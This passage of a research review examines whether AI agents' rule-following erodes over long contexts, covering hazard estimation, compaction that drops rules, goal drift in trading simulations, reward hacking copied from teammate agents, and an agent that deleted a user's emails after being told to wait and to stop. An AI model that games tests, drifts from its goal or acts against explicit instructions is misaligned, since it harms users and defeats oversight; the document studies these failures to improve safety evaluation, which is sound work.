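In the middle row, the agent gets safer with every decision but still eventually violates the rule. The certainty of eventual failure is therefore not evidence of erosion. That certainty may not matter in practice, because a constant hazard of one in a billion per decision also makes a violation certain if the agent runs forever. The theorem no longer applies if a developer brings the hazard to zero, for instance with ordinary software that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model proposes.

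### Estimating the hazard from logs

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to estimate a hazard rate from records of agents' steps. It follows agents for up to 20 steps and counts an agent's first claim, which ends its run, as the failure. The same method works for a safety rule. For each opportunity to break the rule, the researcher divides the number of first violations at that opportunity by the number of runs that reached it without a violation. This table uses invented figures.

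| Opportunity | Clean runs that reach it | First violations | Hazard | Clean runs that end before the next opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 46 |
| 2 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 47 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 98 |

Dividing by all 200 runs each time would give 2, 1.5 and 1 percent, and the agent would seem to become safer as it worked. Multiplying the chances of staying clean at each opportunity gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of the share of runs that would remain clean if none had stopped early. Here the curve ends at 94 percent.

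This works only if runs end for reasons unrelated to their risk. If confused agents tend to crash before they can do damage, the remaining runs come from more careful agents, and the estimated hazard is too low. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends counting each way a run can end as a separate outcome, but notes that evaluations seldom record the data this requires for each attempt. The log should also date a violation to the decision that caused it, because failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late in 1,794 coding runs cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

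With enough runs, a researcher can fit the model

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *α*ₜ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …,

where *α*ₜ is the baseline at opportunity *t* and the *x*'s are features such as the size of the context or the strength of the temptation. If the baseline still rises once the model includes the difficulty of each decision, there is something to explain.

Pooling different tasks can hide such a rise. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard of 10 percent and half have 0.1 percent. The average hazard starts at about 5 percent. After 30 opportunities, most runs on the risky tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs falls to about 0.5 percent, even though no agent's behavior has changed.

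This problem has complicated a debate about whether agents fail more or less often as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that agents' results on research-engineering tasks fit well with a constant hazard, meaning a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord's later *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concluded that the hazard falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't establish that the hazard falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even when the hazard within each task is constant or rising.

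Running each task several times helps show how much of the falling curve comes from differences between tasks. If a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, those differences explain much of the curve, and the hazard within each task may well be rising. Zhao applied this test to public data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In the older of two datasets, the results for all five frontier models were evidence against a steady or falling hazard. In the newer one, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. Zhao adds that the pattern could also appear if human working time is a poor measure of difficulty for an AI, and that settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths.

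*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored every turn of long data-analysis sessions, which averaged 33 turns. Across five models, accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first. Having more chances to fail can't explain the drop, because each turn was scored separately, but harder questions might, since later turns relied on more of the earlier results. Accuracy was also low when the user asked to return to an earlier version of the analysis, which resembles restoring a permission after withdrawing it. The theory of counting programs suggests that such changes should be difficult to track.

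### A rule from 6,000 tokens earlier

Shen and colleagues tested safety rules directly. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to back up a file of experimental data and then delete it. The user and the agent then chat about Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus architecture. Finally, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file.

The 103 scenarios involved files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. In each, a rule required the agent to take a particular precaution before a sensitive action. Shen and colleagues made four versions of every scenario by varying the length of the history and whether the final request restated the rule. The long history consisted of 56 to 160 harmless messages, or about 6,000 tokens, and was the same whether or not the final request restated the rule. They ran every version five times with each of seven models.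 Software checked whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had taken the precaution first. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task unsafely.

| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short history, rule not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, rule not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
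| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

For GPT-5.5, neither a long history nor the lack of a restated rule did any harm alone, but together they raised unsafe completions from 1 to 12.4 percent. Leaving out the restatement also lowered safe completions from 88.7 to 76.3 percent with a long history, but made almost no difference with a short one. In all seven models, the drop in safe completions from leaving out the restatement was larger with a long history, by 5 to 37 points. Llama-3.1-8B is a poor guide to the other models because half of its runs with a long history and no restatement ended without meaningful progress.

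Shen and colleagues also counted matched pairs in which the agent was safe with the restatement and unsafe without it. For GPT-5.5, these were 11.5 percent of all pairs. Two unrelated runs with the same overall rates would produce about 11 percent such pairs, so the paired figure adds little to what the table shows.

A change in values is an unlikely explanation, since the models nearly always took the precaution when the final request mentioned it. They probably failed to find the rule or to recognize that it still applied. In Qwen3.5-4B, a general reminder in the prompt reduced unsafe completions only from 31.1 to 28.0 percent, but automatically finding the relevant rule and putting it beside the request reduced them to 4.3 percent. Shen and colleagues don't claim to have identified the internal cause. It would help to ask the agent for the rule just before it acts. Du and colleagues found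 with multiple-choice problems that a model may recite information perfectly and still not use it.

Each run contained only one sensitive task, so the increase can't be explained by more chances to break a rule. In a longer run with more such tasks, the total risk would be higher. An agent that resumed ten of them, with an independent 12.4 percent risk each time, would break at least one rule in 73 percent of runs. If the risk were 1 percent each time, it would do so in about 10 percent of runs.

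The result doesn't fit well with the idea that length-generalization failures predict erosion of values. Current models routinely read 6,000 tokens, so GPT-5.5's failure is like a model trained on sums of up to 16 digits getting a 10-digit sum wrong. A poor score on 32-digit sums would give no obvious reason to expect that mistake.

Someone who favors the prediction could reply that models are used to reading 6,000 tokens but not to obeying a rule over that length, since the usual safety example is much shorter. If so, training models on rules with longer gaps should move the point of failure. Researchers could train copies of a model with gaps of up to 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, then test every copy at many lengths. If each copy began to fail just beyond its own training length, overlooking the rule would be a failure of length generalization. Shen and colleagues tested only two history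 lengths, so their experiment can't show this, or whether GPT-5.5's rate would keep rising beyond 6,000 tokens.

### Goals under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of goal drift in language-model agents. They told an agent managing a simulated stock portfolio either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

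One drift score measured how much less of its available budget the agent put into stocks that fit its goal when it was under pressure than when it wasn't. If the share was 80 percent without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score was 0.2. Another score measured how much the agent kept in stocks that it should have sold.

In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles that favored the other goal, but no instruction to switch to it. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models. Instructing the agent in the prompt to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced drift.

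In other runs, the agent first had to maximize profit as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch to pursuing that goal directly. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted afterward. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Models failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

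Arike and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the profit phase's length and content. They replaced the whole phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, and drift fell sharply in almost every case. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings, and drift grew with the number of strings. They conclude that agents continue the pattern in their context, and that this matters more than distance from the instructions.

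They rightly call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The random strings also make the score hard to interpret, because an agent that copies them can't buy or sell anything and so gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal. A single repeated token may be unusually easy to ignore. Pages of plausible financial news would be a fairer test of length.

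### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the same trading simulation for 30 steps and found essentially no drift under pressure in newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The paper then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its profit goal and had each newer model take over for another 10 steps.

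Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady in their own runs, drifted further in the direction GPT-4o mini had taken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

A newer model also inherited GPT-4o mini's stocks, and Menon and colleagues scored its whole portfolio at each step, so an agent that left the portfolio alone would still be scored as having drifted. Something like this happened in a version where the temporary goal lasted 32 steps. Most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 steps. Drift was greater after 32 steps than after 16, but the longer history contained more examples of the other goal as well as more tokens.

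Giving the new agent GPT-4o mini's messages but a neutral portfolio would better isolate the effect of the message history. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini would probably still drift, because they actively moved further from the goal after taking over.

The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first while administrators pressed it to treat the sickest. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue left less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. A model may also prefer one of the two goals, so some of its apparent drift could reflect its values.

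A short test was a poor guide to which models would drift. In the test, Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the next user message. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the system prompt, while the standard Gemini usually followed the user. Yet Qwen3-235B was also one of the models most easily influenced by a bad history.

These experiments also show a limitation of the hazard method. The hazard of a *first* violation covers only agents that have not yet committed one, so it cannot show whether one violation makes another more likely. As in self-conditioning, the risk could rise sharply after the first violation while the first-violation hazard stayed flat. Logs should therefore record later violations too, and some tests should start the agent from a history that already contains violations.

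### Cheating copied from teammates

Agents increasingly work in teams, where the bad example can come from another agent's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. When working alone, 7 percent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

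Agents on a team could read a record of each other's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The record showed agents a way to cheat that worked and gave them reason to think cheating was acceptable. Vaid separated these two effects by changing only the label on the same cheat. Agents copied it much more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected", though most copied it even then. Permission could also increase cheating without an example. When single agents with an empty record read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An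 AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see six neighbors' code. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Most of the rise came from more agents seeing a cheat, since 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12 percent. Plotted against time, the spread of cheating could be mistaken for erosion of values. To separate exposure from length, an evaluator could give agents equally long records with and without a cheat.

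The habit of cheating depended heavily on what remained in the context. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, although the new record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32 percent cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent. Discarding most of a bad history can evidently make an agent safer, but it is dangerous if it also removes a rule.

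### An inbox too big for the context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent running on a home computer to go through an email inbox. According to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident record, lists hundreds of deleted emails, while Fortune describes the loss of the whole inbox.

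According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost the instruction to wait. If so, the agent no longer had that rule to follow. Other instructions may also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive but might have missed one.

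Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop. Those messages were new, so an earlier summary can't have dropped them. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model until the model had finished its current series of actions, but the published screenshots don't show whether this happened.

If the rule was missing from the context, even a model that could use any length of context perfectly would have made the same mistake. In that case the incident was not a failure of length generalization, though it closely resembles one because the model succeeded on a small inbox and failed on a large one.

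### What a summary leaves out

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with GPT-OSS-120B and a simulated mailbox. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Each session was compacted at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then got a message that told it to continue but didn't authorize deletion. It deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions after that.

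Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). Restating the rule in the next message lowered the number of sessions with deletions only from 30 to 13, so the summaries may have done more than omit the rule. One summary, for example, changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

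*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of compaction from that of length more directly. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after compaction they broke it 30 percent of the time on average. One model, GLM-5.1, also never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60 percent of the time, and the rate returned to zero when the rule was put back into the same summary.

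Shen and colleagues saw violations at about the same length with the rule still in the context, including a rate of 8.9 percent for the related GLM-5.2. The tasks probably explain the difference. Chen's rules were standing policies that the later request clearly broke, while Shen's agents had to remember an extra precaution from an earlier task after a long chat about something else.

Chen found that compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, by only 6. A summary can't remove what safety training has stored in the weights. Compaction is therefore a very good explanation for lost user instructions but a poor one for the erosion of trained refusals.

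Compaction loses a larger share of rules as the original context gets longer. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of tool-using sessions kept about 90 percent of rules when the original context was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same size, so longer contexts left less room for the rules. A length-generalization test could predict this loss only if it tested summarizing, using the model that writes the summaries. Chen found that GLM-5.1's violation rate was 53 percent with summaries written by a DeepSeek model and 7 percent with its own.

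Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents' scores on the programs barely changed with the amount of compaction, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the loss.

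In these runs, however, the cheating began before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summaries didn't start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the omissions, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat that rule in a summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81 percent of users' constraints, far more than the average of 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' main tests, which mostly used smaller models and inserted each rule once into a long, often unrelated history. Summaries of the real sessions still dropped 37 percent of instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6 percent of those about what to build. An agent can often rediscover a requested feature by rereading its own code, but it can't learn from the code which folder to leave alone.

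If a summary drops a rule, the hazard should jump when the summary replaces the history. If different runs reach that point at different steps, averaging them by step number will blur the jumps into a smooth rise that looks like gradual erosion. Researchers can avoid this by aligning the runs at their first compaction and recording, at each opportunity to break the rule, whether the rule is still in the context.

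## Testing the prediction across models

Most of the experiments so far measure how length affects each model separately. To decide which models need expensive long-context safety tests, an evaluator has to know whether the models that lose more accuracy on algorithmic tasks as inputs grow also show a larger decline in safe behavior. Accuracy and safe behavior can both decline in every model without the larger declines occurring in the same models.

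Suppose two models take both kinds of test while the context grows from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Algorithm score, short to long | Safety score, short to long |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 to 50 | 90 to 60 |
| B | 95 to 30 | 90 to 70 |

Within each model, the two scores fall together, and the correlation across all four pairs of scores is 0.86. But model B loses 20 points more than model A on the algorithm and 10 points fewer on safety, so an evaluator who used the algorithm to choose the safer model would choose the wrong one.

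Some standard methods don't help with this. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a technique that estimates the association within individuals measured several times, and they warn that the pattern between individuals may differ. The technique correctly gives 0.93 for models A and B, but that doesn't help us choose between them.

### One slope per model

To compare models, a researcher can reduce each curve to a single number by fitting

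score = *a* − *b* log₂(*L*/*L*₀),

where *L* is the length, *L*₀ is the shortest length tested and *b* is the number of points lost each time the length doubles. From 1,000 to 32,000 tokens is five doublings, so model A loses 9 points per doubling on the algorithm and 6 on safety, while B loses 13 and 4. Each model then counts once, however many questions it answered. A straight line is a poor summary of a model like Grok 4 Fast, whose behavior changed abruptly. For such models, the total fall between two fixed lengths is safer.

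A correlation between the two slopes could still come from general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that two benchmarks used in research on supervising advanced AI had correlations of 78 and 89 percent with general capabilities. To hold ability and size constant, the researcher can fit

safety slope = β₀ + β₁ (algorithm slope) + β₂ (general ability) + β₃ log(size) + β₄ (short safety score) + error.

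The prediction is that β₁ is positive. The size term can be used only for models whose developers publish their size, which excludes most leading commercial models.

A warning sign has to work on models nobody has tested yet, so a positive β₁ in the models used for the fit isn't enough. The researcher should leave out one family of models, such as all the Llamas, fit the equation to the rest and use it to predict the safety slopes of the family left out, then repeat this for every family. Repeating the whole procedure without the algorithm slope shows whether including that slope reduces the prediction errors.

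Even if length-generalization failures and value erosion are related, the relationship may not much reduce the errors in predicting one from the other. A correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variation and shrinks the typical error by only 13 percent.

### How many models?

By a common convention, a study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect it is looking for, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a correlation of 0.5, that takes 29 models, according to *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software*, a tutorial for medical researchers. A good approximation for any correlation *r* is

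*n* = 3 + (2.80 / artanh *r*)²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. A correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 models and one of 0.7 about 14.

These figures assume that each slope is exact, but if models A and B each answered 100 safety questions at each length, the 10-point difference between their falls in safety would have a standard error of about 8 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. Psychologists who study how people change over time have the same difficulty, and *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance* explains how the reliability of individual slopes affects a study's statistical power. If 30 percent of the variation in each set of slopes is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.35, and the study will need about 62 models to detect it.

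Models from one family aren't independent either, because they share training data and methods. Suppose there are four models per family, and the slopes of any two relatives correlate at 0.7 on both kinds of test. The required number then grows by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 2.5,

from 29 to about 72, even with exact slopes.

Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it by estimating one correlation across language families and another across the languages within them. In one example, the correlation at the level of individual languages was 0.50, with a plausible range of −0.67 to 0.98. A study of language models from a handful of developers could easily produce an estimate that imprecise.

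### Does short-context safety predict long-context safety?

No published study appears to have compared algorithmic slopes with safety slopes across models. Hadeliya and colleagues came close by measuring performance on harmless tasks and refusals in the same agents, but tested only four models, and refusal trends in two of them were opposite. Several larger benchmarks address parts of the question.

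*LongSafety*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether short-context safety predicts long-context safety. Its 1,543 tasks pair web documents, averaging 5,424 words, with instructions that invite harmful answers. Sixteen models answered the instructions with and without the documents. All were less safe with the documents, by amounts ranging from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The benchmark's warning that short tests are a poor guide applies to some models more than others. The correlation between the models' rankings without documents and with them is 0.73 for all 16 models, 0.90 for the eight closed models, and 0.10 for the eight open ones. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ranked second among the open models without documents and seventh with them. But eight models are too few to settle much. In a group that small, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere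 from about −0.65 to 0.75.

The size of the losses is also doubtful. *LongSafety* ran each long task twice, with the instruction before and after the documents, and counted it as safe only if both answers were safe. The short version needed only one safe answer. If each answer independently had a 75 percent chance of being safe, a model would score 75 percent on the short version and 56 percent on the long one, even if length had no effect.

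The open models also show why the equation includes the short safety score. Their short scores and their losses correlate at 0.89, mainly because they all ended up between 12 and 31 percent, so those that started higher lost more. Without the short score in the equation, anything that predicts a good short score would seem to predict erosion.

*BLINDSPOT*, a newer benchmark by Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces where users, documents or tools pushed them toward forbidden actions. The models ranked in almost the same order after one turn as after the full run, which averaged 14.7 turns, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two rankings. GPT-4o took a forbidden action in 5 percent of runs when limited to one turn and in 22 percent of full runs. For Mistral Large 3, the figures were 18 and 58 percent.

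The one-turn runs in *BLINDSPOT* were the beginnings of its longer scenarios, whereas *LongSafety* shortened its tasks by removing the documents, which were part of what made the tasks dangerous. The rise in failures in *BLINDSPOT* isn't evidence of erosion either, since GPT-4o would have failed in about 53 percent of runs by turn 15 even if its risk had stayed at 5 percent per turn.

General ability could explain much of the difference between the models. Those that completed more of the permitted tasks also took fewer forbidden actions, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation rises to 0.97 without Claude Opus 4.6, which was very safe but completed only 72 percent of permitted tasks. These correlations use overall scores, not slopes, but they are so strong that almost any test of ability would seem to predict safety.

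### Ability and safety measured at two lengths

Shen and colleagues' experiments with overlooked safety rules allow a rough comparison of how task completion and safety change as histories grow longer. When the rule is not restated, the fall in the share of tasks completed between the short and long histories correlates at 0.68 with the rise in unsafe completions across seven models. This correlation depends heavily on Qwen3.5-4B, which had by far the largest change on both measures. Without it, the correlation among the other six models is 0.14.

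Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, give stronger evidence that one kind of loss can occur without the other. They tested 15 models with no filler and with 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of book text. When the harmful request was explicit in the context, the average share of safe answers fell only from 100 to 95 percent. When a model could recognize the harm only by combining information from different parts of the context, the share fell from 55 to 42 percent.

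Fu and colleagues also measured GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on harmless versions of the same tasks. When the model had to combine scattered information, its accuracy at 64,000 tokens was still at least 95 percent, but its rate of safe answers on the harmful versions had fallen from 89 to 48 percent. When requests were stated outright, accuracy on the harmless versions fell from 95 to 75 percent, while safety stayed at 99 percent or above. Using this model's drop in accuracy to predict where its safety would decline would therefore have identified the wrong type of task.

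A model's score also depends on which long-context skill the researcher tests. *TrajLong* (2026) compared five variants of Qwen3-14B and found that those better at retrieving information from long texts tended to be better at web browsing but worse at coding, while those better at combining evidence tended to be better at coding. Correlations among five variants of one model can easily arise by chance, but they are a reason to use several algorithmic tasks. *HELMET* (2024) provides stronger evidence because it tested 35 models at 128,000 tokens. None of its simple artificial tasks had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with realistic ones. On the simplest task, finding one fact in filler, most models scored either near zero or perfectly, so there was little variation to correlate with other scores.

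### Size and reasoning

If larger models were better at both kinds of task, size alone could produce a correlation between them. In the algorithmic tasks, size made little difference to parity but helped models keep a running total over many turns. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that larger models answered more questions correctly but remained sensitive to irrelevant text.

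The effect of model size on safety is just as mixed. In *LongSafety*, Llama-3.1-70B lost 30 points and the 8B version lost 61, though the larger model started 19 points lower. GPT-4o lost slightly more than GPT-4o mini. In Fu and colleagues' tests that required combining information, GPT-OSS-120B lost 51 points by 64,000 tokens and GPT-OSS-20B lost 41. Larger Claude 2.0 models also learned faster from many-shot jailbreaks.

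Reasoning has a clearer effect on the slopes. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B's safe answers fell from 72 percent without filler to 12 percent at 64,000 tokens. At high effort, they fell from 92 to 63 percent, a drop about half as large. Reasoning also helped models keep accurate running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, so a sample that mixed reasoning and non-reasoning models could show a correlation due entirely to the difference in reasoning.

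Wu and colleagues' tests with disguised requests showed that the benefit isn't universal. In the trading simulation, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version usually adopted it. However, when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after 16 steps with a temporary goal, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Sonnet.

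### A protocol

The algorithmic tasks should include finding a value stated once, tracking a value that changes repeatedly, and adding long numbers. Similar but wrong values in the text would keep the first task from being too easy. The safety tasks should include refusing a plainly harmful request, keeping a user's rule, obeying a permission that changes, and recognizing harm that depends on several parts of the context. Every safety task needs a matching harmless task to test whether the model still does permitted work. In *BLINDSPOT*, Claude Opus 4.6 took forbidden actions in 4 percent of runs and completed 74 percent of the matching harmless tasks, while Llama-3.3-70B took forbidden actions in 7 percent and completed 98 percent.

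The length-generalization and safety tests should use the same lengths in tokens, such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and, where the context window allows, 256,000. The safety tests also need a version with no filler and one with about 500 words of it. In a smaller *LongSafety* experiment, GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then barely changed, while the Llama models' safety kept falling. A slope fitted only to long contexts would miss GPT-4o's drop. About 1,000 questions per length would keep the noise manageable.

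Researchers should test three types of filler separately, using unrelated prose, documents on the subject of the request, and ordinary conversation. The request should come at the start in half the tests and at the end in the other half. *LongSafety* found that related documents reduced safety more than random words or unrelated documents of the same length, so mixing the fillers would make it hard to separate the effects of content and length. Researchers should also test examples of bad behavior separately, because these may harm the models that use long contexts best.

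**Controls.** General ability should be measured on short-input tests unrelated to safety. The short safety score in the equation should come from different questions from those used to calculate the slope, or the same chance errors will affect both and make them correlate. Reasoning effort should stay fixed, with a second full run at another setting if the budget allows. Refusals should be compared with those on the harmless twins, since *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5-mini tended to refuse when the facts it needed were deep in a long text.

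Every model should also face the same pressure. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three models, whose share of safe replies started at 85–100 percent and fell to 15–44 percent after about 50 replies. Each model argued with a copy of itself, so a more capable model may have faced a more capable opponent. That would distort a comparison between models, though it doesn't matter for showing a decline within one model. Scripted messages avoid this problem but apply less pressure. In *BLINDSPOT*, a simulated user that adapted to the agent's replies raised the rate of forbidden actions by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

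About 72 models from 18 families would be a reasonable target, with no more than four per family and a range of sizes in each. If the researchers can test only 20 or 30 models, they should draw them from as many families as possible.

Researchers should decide what would count against the prediction before they see any results. With the equivalent of 29 independent models, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.37 to 0.37, which rules out a correlation of 0.5 but not one of 0.3. The prediction would fail as a practical warning sign if, after the controls, the whole interval lay below 0.5 and the algorithm slope did not improve predictions for the model families left out. If skill at finding a stated value predicted safety but skill at long addition did not, evaluators should test reading and drop the arithmetic. A clearly negative correlation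 would also refute the prediction, but evaluators could still use it by first testing the models most skilled with long inputs.
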